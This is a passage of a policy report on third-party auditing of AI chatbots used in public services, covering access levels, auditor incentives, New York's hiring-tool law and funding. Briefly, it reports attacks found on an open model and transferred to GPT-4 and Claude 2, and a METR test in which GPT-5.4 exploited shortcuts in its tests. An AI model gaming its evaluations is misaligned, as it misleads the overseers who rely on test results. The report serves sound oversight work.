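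The EU's AI Act requires third-party checks for some high-risk systems, and a government has to designate an assessor as a *notified body* before it can carry them out. The testing company DEKRA received accreditation in March 2026 to assess three categories of biometric AI, such as software that identifies people at a distance, and BSI has been accredited for similar work. By mid-October neither had announced a designation. The EU has moved the deadline for these systems to December 2027, so assessors have more time to qualify.

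Assessors also need criteria. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft audit framework for AI in July 2026, according to the security company usd's *A5* (2026). The framework covers both operators and suppliers of AI systems, so an auditor could apply it to a ministry and its contractor together.

### The British roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government examined the whole market for AI assurance. It counted 524 companies, worth about £1 billion a year to the economy, but could not tell how good their services were. Some certificates in AI assurance already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them. The government also cited a study by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

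The government weighed three ways of raising quality. For the near term, it preferred *professionalisation*, which means certifying or registering individual auditors who have the right skills, as happens with dentists and lawyers. Customers could then look for firms that employ registered people. But a profession needs training courses and agreed boundaries, and AI auditing overlaps with data science, cybersecurity and privacy work. The government thought it too early to create a regulated professional body.

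Another option was *process certification*, a quality mark for a particular procedure such as a bias audit. It would make audits more consistent, but firms often combine procedures differently for each client, and best practice is still changing. The government warned that certificates might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. It also pointed to cybersecurity, where certification under an international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms avoided it because of the cost.

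The government also considered accrediting whole firms but concluded that the market was too young and its services too varied for general requirements. Accrediting certifiers against ISO/IEC 42001 is easier because they all do the same narrow job.

Professionalisation is a sensible start, but it solves only part of a public buyer's problem. A registered auditor may still use a poor set of test questions or see only the chatbot's replies. The government found that assurance firms often can't get the information they need, because clients worry about commercial secrets or don't know what is safe to share. It therefore asked for a map of what each kind of audit requires. It left AI product certification out of the roadmap, so a ministry still has to decide for itself what its chatbot must achieve.

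### The consortium's first year

The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 to carry out this plan. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and Emma McGuigan is its chair. According to BCS, the founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the consortium will initially run for one year.

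By the end of that year, the consortium should have produced a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements on access to information. It should also make recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. In late September, *One year on*, from the technology trade association techUK, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. A public body can't yet put these first outputs in a contract.

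The members know the field well, but some have an interest in the outcome. BSI sells AI assessments and is helping to define the skills assessors should have. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it was chosen to lead the work. The code of ethics is meant to cover independence, and a strict rule would be a good sign that these interests have not shaped the result.

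### BSI's test of finished applications

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* compares three AI assessments that BSI announced on 14 October 2026, without waiting for the consortium. One helps companies prepare high-risk biometric systems for the EU's legal checks, since BSI can't yet perform those checks officially. Another uses NIST's risk framework and an ISO/IEC standard to examine how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, and leads to a certificate and a BSI mark.

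The remaining scheme is the most useful for a public chatbot because it tests the finished application, including the organisation's own documents, instructions, search and filters. The testers can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant to the context, whether they contain abusive language, and how good any summaries are. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises testing against "clearly defined, measurable criteria".

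A BSI test could have caught MyCity's wrong answers, but only if the question writers knew the city's law. The customer receives an evaluation that lists strengths and areas for improvement, and BSI's announcement doesn't set a general pass mark. A buyer who sees "tested by BSI" in a supplier's bid should therefore ask for the full results and the criteria.

### Four levels of access

How much these auditors can establish depends on what they can see. The levels of access below suit a public service, where the agency controls some parts of the system and the model's developer controls others.

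An auditor with *black-box* access can only ask the model questions and mark its replies, either by hand or with software. This can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every possible question. It also rarely reveals a fault's cause.

**Logs and documents.** The auditor also reads records of real conversations, the passages the search retrieved, the agency's own test results and the reasons for its decisions. These records show what happened to users and what officials knew. They can't show what would have happened with a different filter, and they may be incomplete.

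An auditor with access to the settings and filters can check a suspected cause of a fault by changing the instructions, switching off a filter or replacing the search, and then repeating the test. But the underlying model remains closed, so a fault in the model itself will still be hard to explain.

**Model internals.** The auditor can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs and retrain it. Researchers call this full access *white-box*. It helps an auditor find rare failures and hidden abilities, but it doesn't reveal anything about the agency's decisions or how people use the service.

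*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than question a model and read its answers, because the results depend heavily on which questions they choose. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often differs from how it reached the answer.

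With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on an open model and then reusing the attack on the closed ones. Retraining a model on a few harmful examples can also bring back abilities its developer had tried to remove.

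*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because documents alone don't provide concrete evidence about the particular system. With this access, auditors can use the same method on any model, repeat it easily and examine a system before it goes into use, with less risk of leaking trade secrets. The paper also holds that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the same version, with the same settings, that the public uses. Confirming this may require documents or logs.

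One paper treats black-box access as a minimum and the other says a rigorous audit needs more, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Certifiers already accept some evidence from black-box tests. TÜV SÜD will use test results from the company QuantPi, whose method needs no access to a model's internals or training data and reports results with confidence limits. That partnership mainly concerns industrial machines. For a public service, confidence limits are more informative about how a model handles ordinary questions than about how it handles deliberate attacks.

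Casper and colleagues' strongest evidence for white-box access is about attacks and hidden abilities. An agency that wants to know whether its benefits assistant gives correct and equal answers will usually learn more from its logs and settings, which it can share without asking the developer. The agency should secure the right to share them in its contract, because a supplier that runs the whole service may hold the logs.

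When an audit needs access to the model's internals, the developer can provide it without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on its premises, under confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. They note that international nuclear inspectors already work on site. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that protects both the auditor's tests and the developer's model, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

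### One question at each level

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a benefits assistant treats English and Spanish speakers alike. (The figures here are invented.) She writes 400 questions in English, then has a specialist approve the answers and a translator translate the questions into Spanish.

With **questions and answers only**, she finds that the assistant gets 352 right in English (88%) and 320 in Spanish (80%). It answers 304 correctly in both languages, 48 only in English and 16 only in Spanish. Because the questions come in matched pairs, the uncertainty depends on the questions where the two languages differ:

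standard error = √(48 + 16 − (48 − 16)² / 400) / 400 = 0.020.

The gap is therefore 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the auditor doesn't know what caused the gap, or whether real Spanish speakers ask questions like hers. She should also count how often people in each group are wrongly told they are ineligible, because two groups with equal accuracy can suffer different kinds of error.

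**Logs and documents** help her find out why 48 questions went wrong only in Spanish. In 36 of them, the search failed to find the right passage, probably because most of the guidance is in English. Logs of real conversations show that the assistant refuses 18% of Spanish questions and 9% of English ones. This could be unequal treatment, but Spanish speakers may also ask about more difficult subjects, such as immigration status. Her matched questions avoid this difference in subject, and the logs show how many people any unequal treatment affects. The agency's records show that staff tested the assistant only in English before launch.

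With access to **settings and filters**, she has the software translate each Spanish question into English before searching. The assistant then gets 24 more Spanish questions right, raising its score to 86%. She also relaxes a filter that wrongly flagged some Spanish phrases as requests for legal advice, and four more correct answers bring the score to 87%. If the English score stays at 88%, the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance with 400 questions. The agency now knows what to repair, but it has to check that the relaxed filter doesn't let harmful answers through.

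**Model internals** could help with the harder question of whether the model judges a case differently when it has evidence that the claimant speaks Spanish. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar test for whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. An auditor trains a small program, called a *classifier*, to predict a user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier can't do this, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to users' politics.

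The auditor can't copy this test directly, because any classifier will recognise a question written in Spanish. She would have to write the questions in English and have some claimants mention their first language. If the classifier then found no trace of that language in the model's internal state when the model judged eligibility, she would have some evidence of equal treatment. If it did find a trace, she would still have to alter that part of the state and see whether the answer changed. These methods are imperfect, and for this agency they would add less than the translation experiment did.

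### How sure can an auditor be?

Deeper access usually takes more time and money, so readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it can miss |
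|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Replies from several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Negligence and selective use of good results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
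| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, checks of computer hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

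Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. When they wrote, nobody could carry out levels 3 and 4. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if companies adopted the scheme. But the paper gives a frank account of what each level can miss, so it is useful to sceptics too.

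The levels apply to a whole company because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The paper calls this an *abstraction error*. For example, a developer may offer a well-protected public chatbot but supply a government customer with a version that has different safeguards. An audit of the public version would then provide little evidence about the one officials use.

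A city can't pay for all this itself. Even a level 1 audit could cost as much as the whole MyCity chatbot did. But if 100 agencies shared one $1 million audit of a developer, each would pay $10,000. Each agency would only have to test its own service, which took many participants in Singapore's pilot 50 to 100 hours.

### What the report should disclose

Agencies can share an audit only if the report tells them exactly what the auditor tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists six things that a report on an advanced model should include. For the test in two languages, they might look like this:

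- *The claim.* The assistant answers questions about eligibility as accurately in Spanish as in English.
- *The content of the test.* The report describes the 400 matched questions, their subjects and who agreed the answers.
- *The system.* It names the model version, the instructions, the search and the filters.
- *The budget.* It gives the number of tries per question and the limits on time and computing.
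- *The method of drawing out performance.* It explains whether testers rephrased questions or changed the set-up to get better answers.
- *Checks on validity.* It reports how many answers were refusals, whether the model had seen the questions before and how many questions turned out to be faulty.

Checking a test's validity can greatly change its result. OpenAI describes a METR test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but reviewers found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

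Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When AISI raised that limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million *tokens*, or pieces of words, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A report that left out the limit would make the lower result look like the most the model could do.

The playbook comes from a company that outsiders test, and its list omits who paid the evaluator and whether the developer could change or block the report. Brundage and colleagues would add the auditor's financial ties and the level of assurance. They would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company could publish a shortened version, but its board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report.

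Governments' testing institutes have also agreed on advice for outside evaluators, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). If software marks the answers, evaluators should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also record every change they make to the test and its effect on the result. Without that record, an auditor could adjust the questions until the gap between English and Spanish disappeared, and report only the final score.

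### When the model changes after the audit

Even a complete report can go out of date within days. The supplier may replace the model, an official may rewrite the instructions, or a new filter may start blocking Spanish questions again. Brundage and colleagues call these changes *configuration drift*. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and each audit to lapse automatically when an important condition changes.

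They suggest different schedules for different parts. An auditor might examine things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for incidents, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously watch for changes in the system's behaviour. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper on essential services by the trade association techUK, also calls for a move from one-off assessments to continuous assurance.

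For the benefits assistant, the auditor could leave the agency a script that repeats the 400 matched questions after every change. Suppose that after an update the assistant gets 20 questions wrong that it used to get right, and eight right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points, with a margin of about 2.6 points by the same formula as before. The agency would have reason to pause the update and look at those 20 answers. If the script ran every week, some apparent drops would be due to chance, so the agency should confirm a small drop with fresh questions before blaming the supplier.

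The agency also has to find out when the model has changed. A contract can require the supplier to announce new versions and keep the old one available long enough to compare the two. At level 2 and above, auditors would check for changes themselves by comparing the statistical pattern of the model's replies with the one they recorded during the audit.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Agencies may also learn of new faults from people they did not hire. A journalist who asks a public chatbot about housing vouchers runs little legal risk, but a researcher who tests whether a benefits assistant will reveal another person's address may be breaking the law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes unauthorised access to computer data an offence. The supplier could also close the researcher's account for breaking its terms of use. These risks may deter careful people from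 looking for faults, which criminals could then find first.

Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, promises or laws that protect people who test AI systems in good faith. The protection would apply only to testers who follow established good practice, and victims should still have someone to hold liable. A tester who carelessly exposed a claimant's medical letter, for example, would still be liable.

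An agency could offer testers some protection without waiting for a new law, by publishing a policy that authorises anyone to test its assistant with invented claimants on a separate copy of the service. Testers would have to stop as soon as they reached real personal data, delete what they had seen and report the fault privately. The agency would promise not to take legal action against those who complied, and to let them publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, even if it had not fixed the fault.

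The agency can make that promise only for itself. The model's supplier has its own terms of use, and a prosecutor may not be bound by either organisation's policy. The agency can ask for the supplier's consent when it negotiates the contract, but protection from prosecution would have to come from prosecutors or the legislature.

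## Who should pay the auditor, and have audit rules worked?

In most audit markets, the organisation being audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Professional auditors therefore usually risk losing a client if they report a fault, unlike volunteers who find one in a benefits assistant. After a bad report, the client may hire someone more lenient, and so may others who hear about it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on AI auditing laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The article also includes a comparison to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

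In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). No uniform rules govern the relationship, so a company can still choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from a two-year trial in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The scheme's existing safeguards required auditors to renew their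 certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to revoke their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost up to 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system. They assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees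 per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the same colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and other particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

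Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly when the plant they were auditing did not pay them, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

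A simple calculation shows why the changes work together. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $80,000 in future fees from a client and would lose them by reporting a failure. If discovery of a false pass would cost the auditor $200,000 in lost accreditation and other work, and the chance of discovery is *q*, honesty pays only if

*q* × $200,000 > $80,000,

so *q* must be above 40%. (The figures are invented, and many auditors are honest even when it costs them money.) If a fund assigns auditors at random, a bad report costs the auditor no future work, and even a small chance of discovery is enough. Without any checks, though, a plant could still bribe the auditor it had been given.

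Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. The money in the central fund was also raised for the study, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the plants had to finance the fund themselves and could press for a say in running it.

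### What carries over to AI

Auditors have the same incentive to please a client that owns a chatbot as one that owns a textile mill. Gujarat is also a reason not to rely on rotation, since auditors there already had to change clients every three years and still reported falsely.

Two conditions that made the reform work are mostly missing for AI. One is a regulator that acts on bad reports. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. The other is an agreed measurement. For particles, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers sampled at the same point in the plant with the same technology. There is no agreed measurement of an AI system's safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results mean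 much outside the settings where they were obtained. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

A public chatbot is easier to check than AI in general, because the law often determines the right answer. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot got 95% of its answers right. A second specialist rechecks a random sample of 100 answers the auditor passed and finds 12 wrong. If the specialist is correct and the auditor didn't mark any correct answers wrong, the true accuracy is about 0.95 × 0.88, or 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 90%. This check would expose careless or dishonest marking but not a choice of easy questions, so someone other than the auditor or the supplier should choose the questions.

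### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has run the main trial of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers, including city agencies, from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

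The central measure is the *impact ratio*, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects at the highest rate. An example in the official rules, reprinted with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), has a tool that selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

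Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the same example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Leaving out these groups avoids misleading figures, but the audit then doesn't show how the tool treats those applicants.

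Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers for audits as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5% and 3%. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The researchers call this *null compliance*, because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

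Much of this uncertainty comes from how the law defines a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process, and applicants can't tell whether those descriptions are true.

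Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and city guidance says that employers needn't act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for ignoring the audit rule, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

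Some employers stopped using the tools to avoid the choice, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. That could be good or bad for applicants, because the law doesn't require an audit of the human recruiters who take over.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, called this enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls about hiring tools to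 the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had received very few complaints in two years and had not checked whether the helpline was passing them on (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). It had arranged for help from the city's technology office because it lacked technical staff, but it made little use of that help.

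A public register would have made enforcement easier. Under the current law, each employer posts its audit on its own website, so an inspector has to search hundreds of sites and can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit was required to have one. If every employer had to file in the register either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool, the inspector could start by checking the statements.

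Better enforcement would not remove the conflict of interest. The rules bar auditors who helped to build or use the tool, work for the employer or supplier, or have a financial interest in either. But they let the employer choose and pay the auditor, and they don't require anyone to repeat a sample of audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In these respects, New York's system resembles Gujarat's before the trial, except that Gujarat's auditors had a standard to measure against.

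The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has since gained more money and staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists automated decisions among the department's priorities. Unlike the city's law, Connecticut's, which applies from October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated decision tools but not to have them audited.

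### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to change who chooses the auditor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they propose a federal intermediary between AI developers and auditing firms. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

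The proposal includes two of the changes tested in Gujarat, neutral assignment of auditors and payment through an intermediary. Repeat checks are not among its four main recommendations, though government oversight could provide them. The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out, just as a New York employer can decide that its software falls outside the law. The fee would work better if large customers, such as federal agencies, refused to buy from developers that had not joined.

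Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a clearinghouse under federal oversight could also face political pressure. A charter that fixed its funding for several years and required it to publish every report would offer some protection.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. They identified five things a designer has to settle: who decides what to audit, how auditors stay independent, what access and legal protection they get, what professional standards they meet, and what happens after the report. The clearinghouse mainly addresses two of these, independence and professional standards. Every system they compared gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which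 outside testers of AI often lack.

Raji and colleagues also want auditing to be open to people whom no company or agency has invited, such as journalists, academics and representatives of those the system affects. Their example is NIST's regular test of face recognition, which for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades, a study by outside researchers, drew attention to the problem. Some systems were later found to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. An accredited auditor assigned to run the standard test would have missed these differences too. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by setting aside part of its fees for tests that outsiders propose.

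### How third-party assessment can go wrong

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites Local Law 144 as a law whose scope was apparently too narrow to change what employers do.

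Matt O'Shaughnessy, one of Bogen's co-authors, also sees a drawback in compulsory audits. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements stop companies from testing for show. Both can be right, depending on what the law requires. An employer in New York can comply with the audit rule by publishing a table of ratios, while a Gujarat plant with a bad reading could have its electricity cut off.

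Policymakers who mandate an audit should also match the assessor's independence and the breadth of the assessment to their goals, as an earlier report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) advises. A city that wants to improve a prototype may learn most from a consultant who works closely with the developers. If it wants to reassure residents that the finished chatbot is accurate, it needs an assessor with no stake in the result.

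### Four ways for a small city to pay

Suppose a small city wants to buy a chatbot for $100,000 a year (an invented figure) and have it audited. The auditor's incentives depend on both who pays for the audit and who chooses the auditor.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the auditor | Main incentive | Main problem for the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Keep the developer's business | The report may cover the standard product and leave out the city's documents and settings |
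| City agency | The agency | Satisfy the buyer | Officials want to find faults before they sign, but may prefer not to hear of them after launch |
| Pooled levy | A fund | Stay on the fund's list by being accurate, if the fund checks | The contributors may try to control the fund |
| Public budget | An audit office | Satisfy legislators and the public | Politicians can cut the budget, and a small city may wait years for its turn |

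If the developer pays for the audit, the cost ends up in the price of the chatbot, so the city saves little and gives up control of the audit. The city should treat the report as it would a supplier's reference and ask to see the raw results.

It is better for the city to hire the auditor itself before it signs a contract, when unfavorable findings can still save it money. After launch, the same officials may have a decision to defend, as New York's technology office did with MyCity, so they could ask the state's audit office to draw an auditor from a list, at a fixed fee, and commit in advance to publishing the report.

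Cost is the main obstacle to a city doing this alone. Suppose a thorough audit of a chatbot product costs $60,000 and a test with the city's own documents costs another $5,000. Together, they would add 65% to the first year's bill. If 40 such cities bought four products between them and pooled the work, they would need four thorough audits and 40 local tests. This would cost $440,000, or $11,000 per city. Repeating a random 20% of the local tests, as in Gujarat, would add $1,000 per city.

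*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar pool for the largest developers. Each would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provide the initial money. That would get the fund started quickly, but a developer that can stop contributing after a bad report still has influence over the assessors. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their money in this way. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

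Public funding removes the auditor's commercial conflict of interest. The State Comptroller did not depend on fees from New York City and openly criticised its enforcement. But a publicly funded body can still be weak or unstable. The director of the US testing centre CAISSI lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a successor resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

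A pooled levy looks best for the small city, provided that the state or an association of cities runs the fund and an outside team repeats some of the tests. No one has tried this for public-service chatbots. Until such a fund exists, the city can pay for its own audit before signing and let someone else choose the auditor.

### Liability and the limits of a certificate

Even a well-paid auditor makes mistakes. If an audited chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that a landlord may lock her out, the city, the supplier and the auditor could each blame the others. The contract should settle which of them compensates her, and the audit shouldn't reduce her rights.

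Some proposals would give companies legal benefits for passing an audit. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, promotes a model in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private firms verify that AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity", which could encourage them to take part. If legal clarity means immunity from lawsuits, however, the person harmed by an auditor's mistake would bear the loss, and companies would have even more reason to look for a lenient verifier. Connecticut's employment law is more cautious. Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but evidence of testing for bias can be considered.

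The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, has suggested that healthy independent evaluation may depend on auditors facing some liability themselves. A small firm could not insure itself against every wrong answer a chatbot gives, so it would be more practical to hold auditors responsible for negligence, such as reporting tests they never ran. Insurers could also demand audits before they cover an AI company or a business that relies on AI. Miles Brundage, founder of an institute that campaigns for independent audits, predicts this in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Because insurers have to pay claims, they have a financial reason to prefer strict auditors.

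An accurate certificate can also mislead people. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. The figure had no bearing on whether the company had collected people's photographs lawfully, which was the subject of several court cases. A chatbot correctly certified as accurate in English might likewise be the wrong choice for a city where many residents speak Spanish.

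The city can guard against this by requiring a named official to write a short justification before the chatbot launches. The justification would state which version the auditor tested, which of the city's needs the audit did not cover, and why the official thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

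## How does a group of organisations turn a test into a standard that public bodies use?

The official who writes that justification would find it easier with a standard to cite. Without one, each city has to decide what counts as a correct answer, how many questions to ask and what score is good enough. A supplier with 40 city customers could then face 40 different tests. Settling these questions once for everyone takes seven steps. The table illustrates them with an invented requirement that a benefits chatbot should turn away no more than 1% of eligible people.

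| Step | For the benefits chatbot | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree terms | Decide whether "you may not qualify" counts as turning someone away | Two honest testers count different things |
| Write a protocol | Fix the questions, settings, number of tries and marking rules | Testers can pick the conditions that give the result they want |
| Have several laboratories run it | Three laboratories test the same chatbot | Nobody knows whether a score reflects the chatbot or the laboratory |
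| Revise | Rewrite instructions that the laboratories read differently | The same disagreements come back as disputes with suppliers |
| Adopt by consensus | Agencies, suppliers, testers and claimants' groups approve the text | People who had no say ignore the standard or fight it |
| Accredit assessors | Check that a laboratory finds mistakes planted in a trial chatbot | A supplier can shop around for the weakest tester |
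| Write it into contracts or law | A chatbot that fails goes offline until the supplier repairs it | A bad result has no consequences |

### Terms and protocol

New York's technology office and its auditors disagreed about MyCity's accuracy partly because they counted questions differently. Specialists also use the same words to mean different things. The British government's testing guide uses "evaluation" only for tests of the model inside a system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of national AI institutes, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks given to a model and notes that others call this a benchmark.

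A protocol also has to balance the risk of passing a bad chatbot against the risk of failing a good one. Suppose the testers ask 300 independent questions on behalf of eligible people and allow no wrong refusals. A chatbot that wrongly refuses 1% of the time would pass with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. But a chatbot with half that error rate would pass only about 22% of the time, which would be unfair to its supplier. With 3,000 independent questions and up to 20 wrong refusals allowed, the first chatbot would still pass less than 5% of the time, while the better one would pass about 92% of the time. The fairer test needs ten times as many questions, so the people who write the protocol also have to decide who pays for them.

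### One test in three laboratories

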